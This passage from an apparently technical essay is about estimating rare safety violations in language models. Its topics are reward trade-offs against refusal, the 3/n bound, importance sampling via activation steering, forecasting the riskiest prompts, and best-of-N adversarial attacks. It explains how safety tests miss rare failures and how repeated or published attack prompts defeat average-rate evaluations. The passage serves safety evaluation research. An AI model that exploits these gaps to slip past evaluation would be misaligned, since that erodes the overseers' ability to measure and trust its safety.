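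It's weaker support for using the same reward to enforce a prohibition. The reward allows trade-offs among minor violations: an answer with h = 0.95 and s = 0.9 earns about 0.86, more than the perfectly safe explanation, which earns 0.7. An answer that is certain to be a severe violation earns nothing, but one that is only likely to be a severe violation can still earn more on average than a refusal. Suppose a good refusal earns 0.4, and a full answer to some type of request earns 1 when it's harmless and 0 when it's a severe violation. If it's a violation half the time, the full answer averages 0.5, so training favours it. Training favours refusal only when the chance of a violation exceeds 60%.

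For a developer who considers a miss 1,000 times as bad as a false refusal, that threshold should be about 0.1%. Under the same assumptions, a severe violation would need a score of about −600 instead of 0. The grader would have to be extremely reliable, because one false alarm would cancel the reward from hundreds of good answers.

Other developers have moved in a similar direction. Yuan and colleagues point to Anthropic's February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reports a preference for responses that follow the policy and are more helpful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider move in research from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives, but its own method does not change which requests the model refuses. It adjusts the model's activations during generation so that a refusal includes an explanation and something constructive. This suits requests for nerve-agent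 instructions better, because even a partial answer may reveal too much.

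## Testing for rare violations after training

After training, a developer can check whether the system is safe to use by running it many times and counting the violations. If violations are rare, the count will often be zero even though the system can still commit them, so a count of zero is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

### The 3/n bound

If the true violation rate is p, the chance that n independent trials contain no violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean test leaves plausible:

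$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A developer who sees no violations in 3,000 trials can be 95% confident only that the violation rate is below 0.1%. The delivery robot's log has a violation rate of 0.1%, so even an untrained robot would complete 3,000 trials without a violation one time in twenty.

The table shows what a clean test leaves possible for a system that people use 10 million times a day.

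| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the violation rate | Violations a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 10 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about 3 million clean trials, or 57 years of continuous ten-minute runs for the robot. The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero. But the bound holds only if the grader notices every violation. If the grader misses half of them, the bound after n clean trials doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

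A developer who knows which requests are dangerous can learn much more by testing those requests than by sampling ordinary prompts. If 1 prompt in 1,000 asks how to make a nerve agent, 3,000 ordinary prompts include only about three such requests. If the developer instead tests 3,000 nerve-agent requests and finds no violations, that limits the compliance rate on them to 0.1% and the violation rate across all prompts to one in a million. These limits hold only if the test requests resemble the ones that users send.

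### Accuracy on mixed pairs

Developers also test the reward model, usually by checking how often it agrees with judges on pairs held out of training. This average is almost useless for checking whether the model has learned a prohibition. In a test of 10,000 pairs, getting all 20 mixed pairs wrong lowers agreement by only 0.2 percentage points. If the model agrees with judges on 70% of pairs, the standard error is about 0.46 points, more than twice that drop.

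Developers should therefore report accuracy on mixed pairs separately, with a confidence interval. If the model gets 20 out of 20 right, the 95% lower bound on its accuracy is 86%. But those pairs contain only ten different violating runs, so 74% is a fairer bound. To show with 95% confidence that the model ranks at least 99% of mixed pairs correctly, developers would need about 300 independent mixed pairs with no mistakes. Getting that many would take about 150,000 random pairs.

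The choice of mixed pairs for the test also matters. A reward model with a penalty of 2.9 ranks the clean run higher whenever the two runs are otherwise equal. It could therefore score 100% on a test made up of such pairs, and the robot could still go through the play area when roadworks close the main path. The most useful test pairs are ones where the violation saved a lot of time.

### One answer to each prompt

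Chatbot benchmarks often collect only one answer to each prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five models 313 harmful questions without disguising them. For each question, they first generated one answer by always choosing the most likely next token, then sampled 10,000 answers. The table shows the share of questions that produced at least one answer an automatic judge rated harmful.

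| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With this many samples, even rare mistakes by the judge could inflate the results. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of questions whose answers were all safe. But the same judge scored all five models, and Olmo's result suggests that false alarms account for at most about 18% of questions. Most of the increase for the two larger Llama and Qwen models is therefore probably real.

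Taking a few more samples doesn't help much. With three answers per prompt, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found no failures in 81.7% of prompt-model pairs. Three answers without a failure rule out only failure rates above 63% for that prompt.

The failures in that study came mostly from a few prompts. The 3/n bound assumes independent trials, and when failures cluster by prompt, 3,000 answers to 30 prompts aren't 3,000 independent trials. If 1% of prompts always produce a violation, a random set of 30 prompts has a 74% chance of containing none of them, however many answers the developer collects.

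### Measuring ordinary use

The most direct way to estimate the average rate is to test the model on real user requests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took the beginnings of de-identified ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the next response. Another model graded the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the team graded real conversations the same way and compared the rates. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

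Across 60 forecasts, the predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated and real environments. Assuming that the previous model's rates would continue was about as accurate overall, though the simulation was usually more accurate where rates changed substantially.

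This is good evidence that developers can forecast fairly common misbehaviour. But the team's threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour was about 0.003%, and by the 3/n rule, detecting misbehaviour that rare takes around 100,000 conversations. At 10 million uses a day, a violation just below that threshold would happen about 300 times a day. Williams and colleagues still consider separate stress tests crucial for such risks.

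### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates a low violation rate by sampling answers from a model altered to commit violations often. It corrects for the alteration by counting each violation as p/q instead of 1, where p is the answer's probability under the real model and q is its probability under the altered one.

Suppose the real model gives one dangerous answer once in 100,000 attempts, and the altered model gives it half the time. Each occurrence from the altered model then counts as 0.00002, the ratio of the two rates. A sample of 1,000 answers from the altered model contains about 500 occurrences, which add up to 0.01. Dividing by 1,000 gives the true rate of 1 in 100,000. A sample of 1,000 from the real model would have a 99% chance of not containing the dangerous answer at all.

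Angell and colleagues make the altered model by steering. They measure how a model's activations differ, on average, between safe and unsafe examples, and add a multiple of that difference to the activations as the model writes. To keep the two models similar, they can switch back to the real one after the first few tokens. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights, and the team tested it only on single-turn questions to models that don't reason before answering.

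Importance sampling can fail badly if steering doesn't make every kind of violation more common. Suppose a second dangerous answer also has a rate of 1 in 100,000, and the altered model gives it no more often than the real one. About 99 tests in 100 will miss it, and their estimates will be half the true total. In the remaining test it will appear and count as a full violation, so the estimate will be about 50 times too high. The method is right on average, but a developer who runs it once will usually get an estimate that is too low.

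*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates the violation rate without the altered model. The method starts many answers at once and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones, using the model's activations at first and a harmfulness score later. Each group then gets about the same number of copies. If a suspicious opening has a weight of 1/1,000, the method might replace it with ten copies weighted 1/10,000 each and continue them separately. Adding up the weights of the answers that end in a violation gives an estimate that is right on average, however the method groups the answers.

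The team tested this on a small story-writing model that produced toxic text about 1.2 times in 100,000. With the best groupings, the average estimate over 40 runs was within 5% of that rate. But the reference rate came from only about 13 toxic stories in a million samples, so the close match is partly luck. Estimates from individual runs also varied by more than the rate itself. With good groupings, the method needed about half as many samples as direct sampling, but with poor ones it needed more.

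A second test is more relevant to unfamiliar violations, which samples aimed at known violations can miss. After sampling, the team widened the definition of toxic text, which raised its rate from 4.4 to 28.9 per 100,000. When they reused the old samples, the importance-sampling method from Angell and colleagues gave an estimate 58% too low, while the estimates from Liu and colleagues' versions were all within about 14%.

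### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

An accurate estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to other prompts, even very similar ones. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 of their questions in 25 ways each, without trying to disguise them. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated rate of harmful answers rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% with the rewording that increased it most.

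Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small set of prompts to forecast how dangerous the riskiest prompt in a much larger set will be. They estimate each prompt's risk, meaning the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour. Let pₙ be the risk that only 1 prompt in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggests that for many distributions

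$$-\ln p_n \propto n^{-k}$$

once n is large enough. Jones and colleagues estimate k and the constant from the ten riskiest test prompts.

Suppose 1 test prompt in 100 has a risk of violation above 1 in 9 million, and 1 in 1,000 has a risk above 1 in 160,000. If p is the risk, −ln p falls by a quarter, from 16 to 12. If it keeps falling by a quarter for each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the riskiest of 10,000 prompts should produce a violation about once in 8,100 attempts, and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in 850. The developer therefore gets a warning before any test prompt has produced a violation.

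In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test prompts were too low 72% of the time.

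To save computation, the experiment measured risk as the probability that a model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, which can be calculated without generating any answers. In a smaller test with sampled answers, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts 75% of the time.

The forecasts assume that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. For example, the operator can't use a forecast fitted to runs near the north gate to predict violations at the hedge. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study changes in the source of prompts, and that adversaries may adapt their prompts to the model.

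### Estimates without a single violation

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) asked whether a developer could estimate a violation rate without finding any input that causes a violation. They fed random text to very small language models, with one to four layers, and counted a "violation" whenever a chosen token was the model's top prediction. They used 4.3 billion samples to measure the true rates, which ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, but limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs of the model.

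One method records the model's activations for many inputs and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Finally, it counts how many of these would produce a chosen token.

The robot's operator could use similar reasoning. If the gate is open in 1 in 1,000 runs, and the robot swerves towards it in 1 in 1,000 runs, both should happen together about once in a million runs. The operator can calculate this without ever seeing the robot enter. But if strong winds both open the gate and push the robot off course, the true rate could be far higher.

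In Wu and Hilton's tests, importance sampling over inputs was more accurate than recombining activations. However, they adjusted every method's estimates using the true rates, which a developer wouldn't know. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared the methods on the same benchmark without this adjustment. Importance sampling often found no triggering inputs for the rarest events and estimated their rate as zero. Recombining activations tended to overestimate the rates.

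Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into more common steps. If activations must pass nine successive thresholds to reach a violation, and the chance of passing each one after reaching the last is one in ten, the overall rate is one in a billion. This method generally had less bias and was usually the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, as they should for a prohibition, recombination did better. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds.

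Methods like this need a score that rises gradually as a violation approaches. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) used a numerical readability scale to steer a story-writing model towards text that was hard to read. There is no such score for how close a robot is to dropping a porcelain cup.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) use a network's weights instead of samples to approximate how its activations are distributed at each layer, through to the output. Their method was sometimes more than 100 times as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation, and its advantage grew as events became rarer. A developer could in principle train a model to lower such an estimate without producing any violations, which would avoid the shortage of examples.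 So far, the results cover only simple networks with random weights and random inputs, which are very different from a trained chatbot.

### Average rates and deliberate search

A low average violation rate doesn't protect against someone who is trying to cause a violation, because they can keep asking. If the model violates the prohibition in 1 of every 1,000 attempts on average, someone who tries 3,000 times has about a 95% chance of getting at least one violation.

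In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 100 attempts per question to predict how often attackers would succeed with 1,000. They also found that results from a single attempt can rank attacks in the wrong order. Against GPT-4.1 mini, one attack was less successful than another on the first try but more successful by the fifteenth.

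Attackers can also change what they ask. A prompt that appears once in a billion ordinary conversations can become common after someone publishes it. Similarly, if teenagers discover that a traffic cone on the path sends the robot through the play area, they can make this happen every afternoon, even if no cone appeared on the path in 3 million test runs.

Search is less suited to measuring ordinary risk. Jones and colleagues point out that it can turn up failures too rare to occur in practice, and can miss others if testers look in the wrong place. Developers should therefore report the average failure rate in ordinary use, with its upper bound, separately from the results of deliberate attacks, with the number of people, hours and attempts involved. If testers find nothing in 1,000 hours of attacks, they have no equivalent of the 3/n bound, because the next attacker may try something none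 of them considered.
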